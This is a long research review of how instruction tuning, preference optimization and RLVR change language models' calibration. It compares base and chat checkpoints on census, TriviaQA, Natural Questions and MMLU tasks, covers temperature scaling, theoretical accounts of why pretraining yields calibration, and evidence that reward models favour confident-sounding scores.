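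The AUC in this study is the probability that the model scores a random person earning above $50,000 higher than a random person earning less.

| Model | AUC, base | AUC, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Yi (34B) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
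| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemma (2B) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

AUC did not fall for any of the eight pairs, while ECE rose for six. Cruz and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern on four other census tasks. The larger Llama 3 comes closest to showing only inflated confidence. Its AUC stayed at 0.86, but it went from 7 points underconfident on average to 22 points overconfident. The base models' scores clustered around 50%, while the chat models' were often near 0% or 100%.

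Temperature scaling cannot correct every model that ranks cases well. The Gemma chat models gave almost everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000, so the 7-billion-parameter model was right only 37% of the time despite its AUC of 0.84. Raising the temperature would move its scores towards 50% but never across it, so the predictions would stay the same. Correcting them would require subtracting a constant from the log-odds of the high-income option.

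This is good evidence that post-training need not destroy a model's ability to tell cases apart on a task the training probably never covered. However, the study ranks people by income, not a model's answers by whether they are right. Evidence on that has to come from open questions.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, measuring confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The instruction-tuned model was more accurate (58.4% versus 47.8%), but its confidence was slightly worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.833 versus 0.847). If each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy would be 82.8% for the instruction-tuned model and 74.0% for the base model. The instruction-tuned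 model is therefore more useful to someone who can skip questions, despite its slightly lower AUROC.

Cacioli also reports results by subject, which few studies do for both versions of a model. The measure here is the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

This ratio is the mutual information between correctness and confidence divided by the entropy of correctness. It is 0 if the confidence carries no information about correctness.

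| Subject | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 |

The chat model's confidence was much less informative about science and technology and more informative about sports. An average over all subjects would hide both changes. The measure fell from 0.300 to 0.263 over all TriviaQA questions but rose from 0.145 to 0.157 on a second set, Natural Questions.

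These differences need confirmation. Cacioli, who works alone, found that the automatic scorer in earlier versions of the paper had marked many right answers wrong, especially those from wordier models, and the corrected scorer still makes some of these errors. The sampling temperature also matters. The base model's score varied by 0.103 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, rising as accuracy fell, while the chat model's hardly changed. The comparison uses a temperature of 1, but at 0.3 the base model's overall score on TriviaQA was probably about 0.20, lower than the chat model's.

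In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), Cole, Zhang and colleagues similarly compared Google's PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The tuning data included neither of their two tests, Natural Questions and AmbigQA (a version that includes ambiguous questions). They measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer or as the share of ten samples that matched the model's most probable answer. Coverage in the table is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while staying at least 80% accurate.

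| Test and confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, probability | 51.7% → 65.8% | 0.843 → 0.833 | 0.141 → 0.098 | 44.2% → 70.7% |
| Natural Questions, samples | 51.7% → 65.8% | 0.830 → 0.797 | 0.103 → 0.137 | 45.4% → 71.2% |
| AmbigQA, probability | 44.8% → 57.6% | 0.731 → 0.698 | 0.316 → 0.356 | 17.4% → 27.3% |
| AmbigQA, samples | 44.8% → 57.6% | 0.821 → 0.794 | 0.120 → 0.137 | 26.2% → 52.9% |

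AUROC fell a little in every row, and coverage rose a lot. Cole and colleagues write that tuning worsened both ranking and calibration when they used the answer's probability. But in their own figures, calibration improved on Natural Questions, where ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.098.

### Why accuracy confuses the comparison

A more accurate model makes different mistakes, and this alone can change the AUROC. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gets 40 right at 80% confidence, 30 wrong at 80% and 30 wrong at 30%. Its AUROC is 0.75, because half of its mistakes have lower confidence than every right answer. If post-training teaches it the answers to the 30 questions it got wrong at 30%, and it now gives them at 80% confidence, accuracy rises to 70%. The AUROC falls to 0.5, even though confidence on the other 70 questions has not changed, because the remaining mistakes all have the same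 confidence as the right answers.

Higher accuracy can also raise the AUROC. When a model guesses, its right answers are due to luck, so no confidence score can separate them from the wrong ones. This probably explains part of the correlation Plaut and colleagues found, since their least accurate model was only 29.1% accurate.

Coverage depends more directly on accuracy. Even with a perfect ranking, PaLM could have covered only about 65% of Natural Questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 82% for Flan-PaLM. The rise in coverage is useful, but it does not show that Flan-PaLM's confidence became more informative.

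The rule for counting an answer as correct can also affect how well a confidence measure appears to separate correct from incorrect answers. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's TriviaQA answers by their similarity to the reference answer. The answer's probability was worse than other confidence measures at separating correct from incorrect answers when the similarity threshold was 0.2 or lower, but the best when it was above 0.8. A chat model that writes longer answers than its base model could therefore gain or lose AUROC because of the scoring rule.

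The census study avoids most of these problems because both versions of a model rank the same people, whose incomes do not depend on the model's answer. For open questions, researchers could compare the two versions on the questions where both give the same answer. The small drops found by Cacioli and by Cole and colleagues may come from a change in which questions the models miss, so they are weak evidence that post-training removed information.

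A larger fall appears when researchers give a chat model more training in mathematics. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They measured how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were before it began to reason, and tested whether this predicted which problems it would solve. On MATH500, the largest of their four problem sets, the AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255, which means that after the training the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail than on those it would solve.

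An AUROC of 0.255 means the model's confidence still carried information but ranked the problems in the wrong order, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.745. Temperature scaling can't reverse it, because the temperature has to be positive. But the same model's confidence in its finished reasoning was useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of its attempts raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. Whether training has damaged discrimination can therefore depend on where in a reply researchers measure confidence.

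### Does a temperature fitted on one task work on another?

If post-training only sharpened a base model's probabilities by a fixed factor, and the base model was well calibrated on every task, one temperature would restore calibration everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 worked on three evaluations, which fits this account. A single temperature fails when a chat model is equally confident on an easy and a hard task. If the four-option model from earlier were 98% confident on every task, T = 2.5 would lower its confidence to 71% on all of them, even though its accuracy would be higher on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

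| Accuracy on the task | Result of T = 2.5 | Temperature the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 points underconfident | 1.8 |
| 71% | Calibrated on average | 2.5 |
| 55% | 16 points overconfident | 3.8 |

A temperature fitted on a familiar task would then leave the model overconfident on harder, unfamiliar ones, where a user most needs the warning.

Chat models can err in opposite directions even on two tasks of the same kind. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, on math problems solved step by step, Qwen3 was overconfident on the harder set and underconfident on the easier one. They did not fit temperatures, but lowering confidence on both sets would worsen calibration on the easier one.

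*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method that learns from several tasks with known answers how to predict a separate temperature for each new task. On MMLU's 1,533 professional law questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a lower calibration error with this method than with the other fast methods tested, including a variant of ordinary temperature scaling. Setting one temperature for a whole dataset also worked better than setting one for each question. Both results suggest that the right temperature differs between tasks but is fairly stable within one.

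*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also argues that a model must be recalibrated when it moves to a new domain, and it fits a new temperature for each model and dataset. Fitting that temperature requires questions from the new domain with known answers. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) instead learns temperatures from a general collection of conversations. A temperature learned this way may reflect uncertainty about wording as much as about facts, because it is fitted on every token of a response.

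*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varied the sampling temperature and found that no value was best for every task and measure. When models stated their confidence over several samples, AUROC typically rose as the temperature increased from very low values to about 0.7, but the best temperature differed between datasets.

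## Which training stage does the damage?

Instruction tuning seems to cause most of the damage to calibration in the two models with the clearest stage-by-stage results, both with 7 billion parameters. Later training made one of them somewhat more overconfident and barely affected the other. In a third model, preference optimization may have done as much harm as instruction tuning. The effects of these later stages are hard to judge because they usually start from a model that instruction tuning has already changed.

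### What checkpoints can and cannot separate

Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.03 and its chat model has an ECE of 0.21. Instruction tuning may have caused the whole rise of 0.18, or none of it. One stage may even have raised the ECE by more than 0.18 before a later stage repaired part of the loss. Checkpoints saved between the stages divide the total into parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{final}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{base}} = (\text{ECE}_{\text{SFT}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{base}}) + (\text{ECE}_{\text{pref}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{SFT}}) + (\text{ECE}_{\text{final}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{pref}})$$

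"SFT" marks the checkpoint after instruction tuning, and "pref" marks the one after preference optimization. The last term covers any further training, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses answers that can be checked.

The amount of overconfidence each training stage adds depends on the order of the stages. For example, suppose a base model is right on 60% of four-option questions, and always gives its top answer a probability of 60% and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If two training stages each sharpen its probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, without changing its answers, the first raises its confidence from 60% to 87% and the second from 87% to 99%. The first stage therefore adds 27 points of overconfidence and the second only 12, although both changed the probabilities in the same way. This makes a small rise at a late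 stage weak evidence that this kind of training is harmless.

### Instruction tuning and PPO on LLaMA-7B

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran the training stages themselves, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model of the first LLaMA family. They tuned it for three epochs (passes through the training data) on one of two datasets. The first, Alpaca, has 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks. The second has 11,000 English exchanges from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. To compare the two, they cut them to the same size.

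The tuned models were tested on the same three tasks as their base models: predicting ordinary text, recalling names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE) on all three. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so most of the added error came from higher confidence. Neither instruction-tuning dataset was built around these tasks, which suggests that the overconfidence spread beyond the tasks the tuning data targeted.

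Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and longer training made it worse in almost every run. One exception was on MMLU, where the model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch on OpenAssistant, but its ECE then rose quickly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the early improvement came from learning to follow instructions. That would fit the experiments by He and colleagues, in which learning the answer format helped calibration but learning to pick the answers harmed it. Measuring calibration only at the end of a stage can therefore miss two opposite effects.

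Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca was more harmful than OpenAssistant because its examples are more alike. When they plotted numerical representations of the responses' meaning, Alpaca's responses formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. But they describe the link to calibration as mostly intuition. The datasets also differ in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from repetitive examples or from machine-written ones. Huang and colleagues later found that Alpaca raised ECE more than two other datasets did for two of their three base models, which gives some support to the result for Alpaca itself.

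Instruction tuning made calibration visibly worse when it trained all the weights, but with LoRA, further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In this experiment, it added about 4 million, less than 0.1% of the model.

The researchers then applied PPO to the model they had tuned on Alpaca. ECE did not rise significantly, and it did not get worse over three epochs. The paper's opening summary states that RLHF helps maintain calibration, but the result supports only the weaker claim in the discussion of the experiment, that RLHF "might not do further harm" to an instruction-tuned model.

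The biggest problem with this comparison is that Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for PPO, while the instruction tuning that did the most damage changed all the weights. Instruction tuning with LoRA also did little further damage with each epoch. The small effect of PPO may therefore come from LoRA rather than from PPO itself.

The PPO run was also light in other ways. Replies could be at most 128 tokens long, and the reward model was another LLaMA, trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses to Alpaca's own instructions, so PPO mostly trained the model on the kind of material it had just seen. Zhu and colleagues do not report how far PPO moved the model from its starting point, so its calibration may have held steady because the model hardly changed. Three epochs of training on Alpaca had also already made it overconfident, which left less room for PPO to increase the calibration error.

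For these reasons, the experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning alone can damage calibration, but much weaker evidence that RLHF does not damage it, especially in models that developers train for far longer and without LoRA.

### Three stages of OLMo 2

The later stages are easier to study in OLMo 2, a more recent model, because the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints taken after instruction tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. *BaseCal* compares the calibration of the 7-billion-parameter versions on 11,313 TriviaQA questions, with a prompt that asks for brief answers and includes five examples. Its main confidence measure is the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

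The table gives the ECE for this measure and two others. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled replies by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.

| Confidence measure | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

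With token probabilities, DPO added 0.033 to the ECE and RLVR another 0.016. With this many questions, chance is unlikely to explain these changes. But they come from a single training run, and another with the same recipe might give somewhat different results.

Instruction tuning probably accounts for more than half of the total rise in ECE. This holds if the base model's ECE on its own answers was below about 0.11. The paper's tables do not list that figure, but its reliability diagrams show the base model as better calibrated than the later checkpoints. The figure was probably well below 0.11, since the base model's ECE was only 0.027 when it scored the finished model's answers. If it was 0.03, instruction tuning would account for about 0.13 of the total rise of 0.18.

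Part of the rise could come from how the answers are worded. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a one-token answer. If it instead writes that token in a sentence with six others, each at 99%, the average token probability rises to 93% even though the model is no more certain of the fact. The brief format and the examples should limit this effect, but *BaseCal* does not report answer lengths for each checkpoint.

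The other two measures point the opposite way. ECE for stated confidence fell by almost a third from the first checkpoint to the last, and ECE for semantic entropy fell by about a quarter. For someone who relies on what the model states about its confidence, the later stages were therefore an improvement. The researchers attribute the uneven results for stated confidence to its heavy reliance on the model's ability to follow instructions. Higher accuracy could also have lowered these errors, but the stage comparison does not include accuracy. (The result for semantic entropy is the weakest of the three, because the researchers had to rescale the measure to a range of 0 to 1 and it is not really a probability of being right.)

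### How much does preference optimization add?

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the damage to preference optimization. It plots the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after DPO, using Tülu, the Allen Institute's post-trained version. The tables give figures only for the finished model and three others. The two tests are ARC-Challenge and a mix of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

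The table below also shows each model's ECE as a share of its error rate, which is the practical ceiling.

| Model | Mixed test: accuracy | Mixed test: ECE | Share of error rate | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | Share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (8B) | 62.3% | 0.195 | 52% | 78.1% | 0.121 | 55% |
| Mistral, DPO (7B) | 63.3% | 0.201 | 55% | 75.7% | 0.132 | 54% |
| OLMo 2, DPO (7B) | 62.1% | 0.156 | 41% | 66.4% | 0.133 | 39% |
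| Vicuna (7B) | 43.4% | 0.142 | 25% | 52.3% | 0.085 | 18% |

The researchers list Vicuna as a model trained with RLHF, but their appendix describes only instruction tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. He et al. had already found that Vicuna models were worse calibrated than their base models, so Vicuna's calibration worsened without any preference optimization.

ECE is also a much smaller share of the error rate in Vicuna than in the three models trained with DPO. That would make sense if DPO adds to the damage from instruction tuning. However, the four models have different base models and training data, and the researchers chose them because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's own release of Llama 3.1, partly because its calibration was decent. The table therefore can't show how much harm DPO does in a typical model.

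Huang and colleagues tuned Tülu's base model on the Tülu 3 mixture without preference optimization. This raised its ECE on GlobalMMLU in English from 0.020 to 0.092, with 61% accuracy after tuning. The finished Tülu has an ECE of 0.195 at almost the same accuracy. On these figures, instruction tuning added about 0.07 and later training about 0.10. The comparison is crude because the tests, the training settings and the way of reading confidence all differ, but it suggests that preference optimization can add much more to ECE than it did in LLaMA-7B or OLMo 2.

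RLVR may have caused some of that 0.10. The researchers describe Tülu as a DPO model, but their download link for it lacks the "DPO" label in their link to the OLMo 2 checkpoint, so they may have tested a later release.

### Calibration before and after RLVR

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward in RLVR carries no signal about how confident the model should be. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks confidence during this kind of training. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, on the DeepScaler dataset using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They tested it on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

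Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also became almost equally sure of every answer, with the variance of its confidences falling from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 8 percentage points to 3).

Higher confidence is justified if accuracy rises as much. Accuracy did improve here, but the researchers conclude that calibration got worse because the model became too confident even when its answers were wrong. DeepScaler is also a collection of mathematics problems, so this result covers only familiar material. The same limit applies to the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model's early confidence rank problems in the wrong order.

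The OLMo 2 result on trivia is more relevant to unfamiliar tasks. RLVR raised the ECE for token probabilities by 0.016 and lowered it for the other two measures. TriviaQA was probably an unfamiliar task for RLVR, but this is not certain because *BaseCal* does not describe the problems used in that stage. The four open reasoning models compared earlier also had mixed results on TriviaQA, but their training varied, so those results do not isolate the effect of RLVR.

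*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots reliability diagrams on MMLU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and for versions trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The base model was well calibrated, and all three trained versions were clearly overconfident. The comparison does not show how much of the overconfidence each kind of training caused, because the paper does not explain whether the GRPO version had already gone through instruction tuning or DPO.

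Reasoning models can be badly calibrated after reinforcement learning. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning had ECEs above 0.25 on six benchmarks, including the factual knowledge tests NQ-Open, PopQA and WebQuestions. On DROP, a reading test on which accuracy was high, one model had an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was about 0.59. Its confidences clustered around its overall accuracy and barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

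These figures describe models after reinforcement learning, and the errors may have been there before it began. But the paper does show that calibration after reinforcement learning depends partly on the supervised training before it. When the researchers added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to improve calibration, the final ECE was lower in 61 of 80 combinations of method and dataset.

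### Do the results conflict?

The measurements conflict less than the papers' conclusions. A rise of 0.033, as in OLMo 2 after DPO, could easily be reported as "no significant" change in a smaller experiment. PPO with LoRA is also much gentler than the full DPO stage of a modern chat model. Preference optimization quite possibly did almost nothing to calibration in LLaMA-7B, a little in OLMo 2 and a lot in Tülu.

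The confidence measure makes a larger difference. In OLMo 2, whether the later stages harmed calibration at all depends on whether confidence is measured by token probabilities or by the model's stated confidence. The model, training data and questions were the same for both measures, so they can't explain the disagreement.

These studies don't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the training's strength. None of them compared instruction tuning with preference optimization using the same starting model and the same amount of change to it.

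### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would start several training runs from one base model:

| Training after pretraining | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Gives the starting point for the next three runs |
| Instruction tuning, then more of it on new examples | Shows the effect of simply training for longer |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO or PPO | Shows what preference optimization adds |
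| Instruction tuning, then RLVR | Shows what RLVR adds |
| DPO or PPO directly on the base model | Shows whether the first stage always does the most harm |
| RLVR directly on the base model | Shows the same for RLVR |

Every run should train all the weights, and a second set of runs could use LoRA throughout. The researchers could measure how far each model's predictions on the same set of prompts have moved from those of its starting point, and compare ECE at equal distances. Equal numbers of training steps would not make the runs comparable, since one step of PPO may change a model much less than one step of instruction tuning. To compare at equal distances, they would need to save checkpoints within each stage, which would also reveal early improvements like the one on OpenAssistant.

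The test questions should come from subjects and formats that none of the training data covered, and ideally be written after the base model's training cutoff. At 70% accuracy, about 3,300 questions are needed to reduce the standard error of the accuracy to 0.8 points, half the change that RLVR caused in OLMo 2. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how much the results vary by chance.

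A comparison of checkpoints should use the same prompt for each and report accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC for token probabilities, sampled confidence and stated confidence. It would also help to analyze separately the questions on which two checkpoints give the same answer, because accuracy is then identical and any change in average overconfidence must come from confidence. Luo and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 and its chat version. Where the two models agreed, their predictions were also similar in the intermediate layers, but the chat version was more confident in its final output.

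If further instruction tuning raised ECE as much as DPO did at the same distance, the amount of training would matter more than its type. If DPO applied directly to the base model harmed calibration as much as instruction tuning usually does, the large share of the damage now attributed to instruction tuning would partly reflect that it comes first. Researchers could test the usual order on new subjects with OLMo 2's published checkpoints, so only the other runs would require training new models.

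## Why would pretraining produce calibration and post-training undo it?

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that is overconfident in a simple, regular way could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence. Post-training either applies this pressure to a narrower set of texts or replaces it with a reward for the best reply. This broad account is plausible, but only one step of the main theory behind it has been fully proved, and there are several competing explanations of what post-training changes.

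### Why overconfidence raises the prediction loss

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nakkiran and colleagues start from what this loss implies for whole answers. They group answers by meaning, as in their experiments, and take the probability of the largest group as the model's confidence.

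Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and rescale, which would bring its confidence down to 60%. More generally, let c be the confidence, a the accuracy at that confidence, and e^τ the factor applied to the top answer. The average loss per question then changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau$$

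At τ = 0, the slope of this function is c − a, which is the calibration gap. If the model is overconfident, a slightly negative τ lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, a slightly positive τ does. When c equals a, no change in τ lowers the loss. In the example, the correction lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question (using natural logarithms). Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should not leave such "easy wins" behind.

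### One proof and two conjectures

The argument has three steps:

1. **Calibration is the same as having no such correction left to make.** Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping answers. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these corrections could barely reduce its loss.
2. **Pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn.** This is an assumption. An earlier theorem gives it partial support: if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then fitting slightly larger networks as well as possible leaves little to gain from them. Real pretraining need not find the best possible fit.
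3. **The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer.** Here they prove only that a small addition to the model could represent the correction. They do not prove that training would find it.

The third step matters because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before the answer is settled. Suppose its top answer is "Paris", with 70% confidence. A reply that starts with "Rome" never gives "Paris" as the answer, one that starts with "Paris" always does, and one that starts with "The" does so 70% of the time. To lower its confidence to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of starting with "Rome" by 1.33 and that of starting with "Paris" by 0.86, and leave "The" unchanged. Working out these factors requires predicting how likely each opening is to lead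 to "Paris", but not whether "Paris" is correct.

If this explanation is right, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small LoRA adapter to directly output the final answers the model would have given. Where the adapter learned this well, the base model was also well calibrated. Results were poor for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

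The test supports the theory, but it covers one model family and one set of problems. Chains of thought also differ from short answers in other ways that could affect calibration. Still, the theory explains why base models are underconfident when they reason step by step, which would otherwise be odd. A model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so it cannot make the correction at the first token.

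The theory covers only confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require far more corrections, too many to learn from a realistic amount of data. A base model could therefore have a low top-answer ECE and still assign poorly calibrated probabilities to its second and third choices.

### No guarantee on unfamiliar material

Strictly, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Models are not pretrained on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that a model trained on a large and varied body of text behaves "as if" it had trained on each benchmark. This requires the model to be close to optimal on every benchmark separately, not just on average. The model must therefore be able to recognize which kind of question it is facing, which is easy when the choice is between trivia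 and algebra.

This assumption is least likely to hold for the tasks where users most need it to. If a type of question makes up one in a million training examples, correcting a ten-point error on it lowers the average loss by about 0.00000002. Training therefore does almost nothing to favor a correction specific to those questions, although a general tendency learned from other questions may still help.

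Nakkiran and colleagues say TruthfulQA fails their requirement because its questions target common misconceptions, so miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory. But Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which shows that base models can be calibrated even where the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Why instruction tuning could still do harm

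Instruction tuning also uses cross-entropy loss, so the theory gives a reason to expect calibration after it. Reinforcement learning and DPO use other objectives, and the theory makes no prediction for them. Nakkiran and colleagues' own comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B found the DPO version significantly miscalibrated and the base and instruction-tuned versions better calibrated. That seems to conflict with the stage-by-stage measurements in which instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration.

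There are two ways to reconcile them. The first is that cross-entropy loss favors calibration only on the text being trained on. Suppose the tuning examples are mostly easy, and the model could predict 95% of their answers. High confidence is then justified on those examples, but a model that learns to be confident in general will be overconfident on a harder task where it is right 65% of the time. This would fit the Quora experiment by He and colleagues, in which learning one narrow task made a model overconfident on MMLU.

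The second possible cause is overfitting, which Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Developers usually stop pretraining a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise, but they often keep training a classifier as long as its accuracy improves. Instruction tuning for several epochs on a small dataset looks more like classifier training. Zhu and colleagues found that further epochs usually made calibration worse, as expected if overfitting were the cause, but they did not test this explanation directly.

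### How a reward sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That reference is normally the instruction-tuned model, but the base model is a simpler starting point for seeing the effect. For a prompt x, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

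Here π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and r the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the optimum is the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

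What this does to calibration depends on the reward. As an illustration, suppose that the reward rises with the reference model's own log-probability, r = α log π_ref. Then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With α = 1.5β, the power is 2.5. A 70/30 split in the base model's probability becomes about 89/11, since 0.7^2.5 is 0.410 and 0.3^2.5 is 0.049. A temperature of T = 2.5 applies the inverse power and restores 70/30 exactly. The same temperature restores the base model's split on every question.

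That would explain why T = 2.5 repaired the calibration of Anthropic's model on three evaluations, but real reward models do not compute log π_ref. A more realistic reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the correct answer to a new question is uncertain, the model can at best learn to favor each answer according to its chance of being right. If the base model is calibrated, that chance is the probability the base model gave the answer. The table compares the two rewards on questions with two possible answers, with β = 1/3 for the second reward.

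| Base model's confidence | After log-probability reward | After right-or-wrong reward | Right-or-wrong reward, then T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 89% | 69% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91% |

The more realistic reward produces nearly the same sharpening, and rescaling with a single temperature undoes most of it. At high confidence, however, the rescaling overcorrects and leaves the model slightly underconfident.

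Both columns describe the optimum, which real training may not reach, but they show that sharpening can happen even when the reward is correct. If a model earns a point for each right answer, always giving the 70% answer earns 0.70 points on average, while sampling the two answers 70/30 earns only 0.58. Without the penalty, the optimum is to give the top answer every time. The token probability of an answer would then measure how likely the model is to give that answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. The model might still have a good estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, and asking in another way could recover it.

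### A reward for sounding sure

A reward for confident wording harms calibration in a different way. Suppose a base model adds either "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" to each answer. It writes "I'm certain" 80% of the time on questions it usually gets right and 20% of the time on questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose post-training then adds a fixed bonus for "I'm certain" large enough to multiply the odds of that phrase by 36.

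| Questions | Base model writes "I'm certain" | After the bonus | After the bonus, then T = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| Usually wrong | 20% | 90% | 65% |

A temperature of 3.6 restores the first row but not the second, and no temperature can bring 90% back below 50%. Correcting this would require subtracting the bonus from the log-odds of "I'm certain" on every question. The Gemma chat models needed the same kind of correction in the census study.

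### Do reward models favor high confidence?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether real reward models give such a bonus. They used RewardBench, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The scores therefore carried no information about quality.

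| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no scores | The models usually preferred the chosen response |
| Chosen with a low score against rejected with a high score | They preferred the rejected response much more often than before |
| The same chosen response with a high and a low score | They consistently preferred the high score |
| The same rejected response with a high and a low score | They consistently preferred the high score |

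The last row is the clearest evidence of bias, since a low score suits a bad answer better than a high one. The two main models were ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and a DPO version of Tülu 2. Leng and colleagues used the Tülu 2 model as a reward model by scoring each response with β log(π/π_ref). The other reward models they tested had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when they left out the instruction that explained the scores.

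The experiment does not establish where the bias comes from. Human raters may like confident answers, but Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward models therefore had little training on this format, and may have defaulted to treating "Confidence: 9" as a sign of quality.

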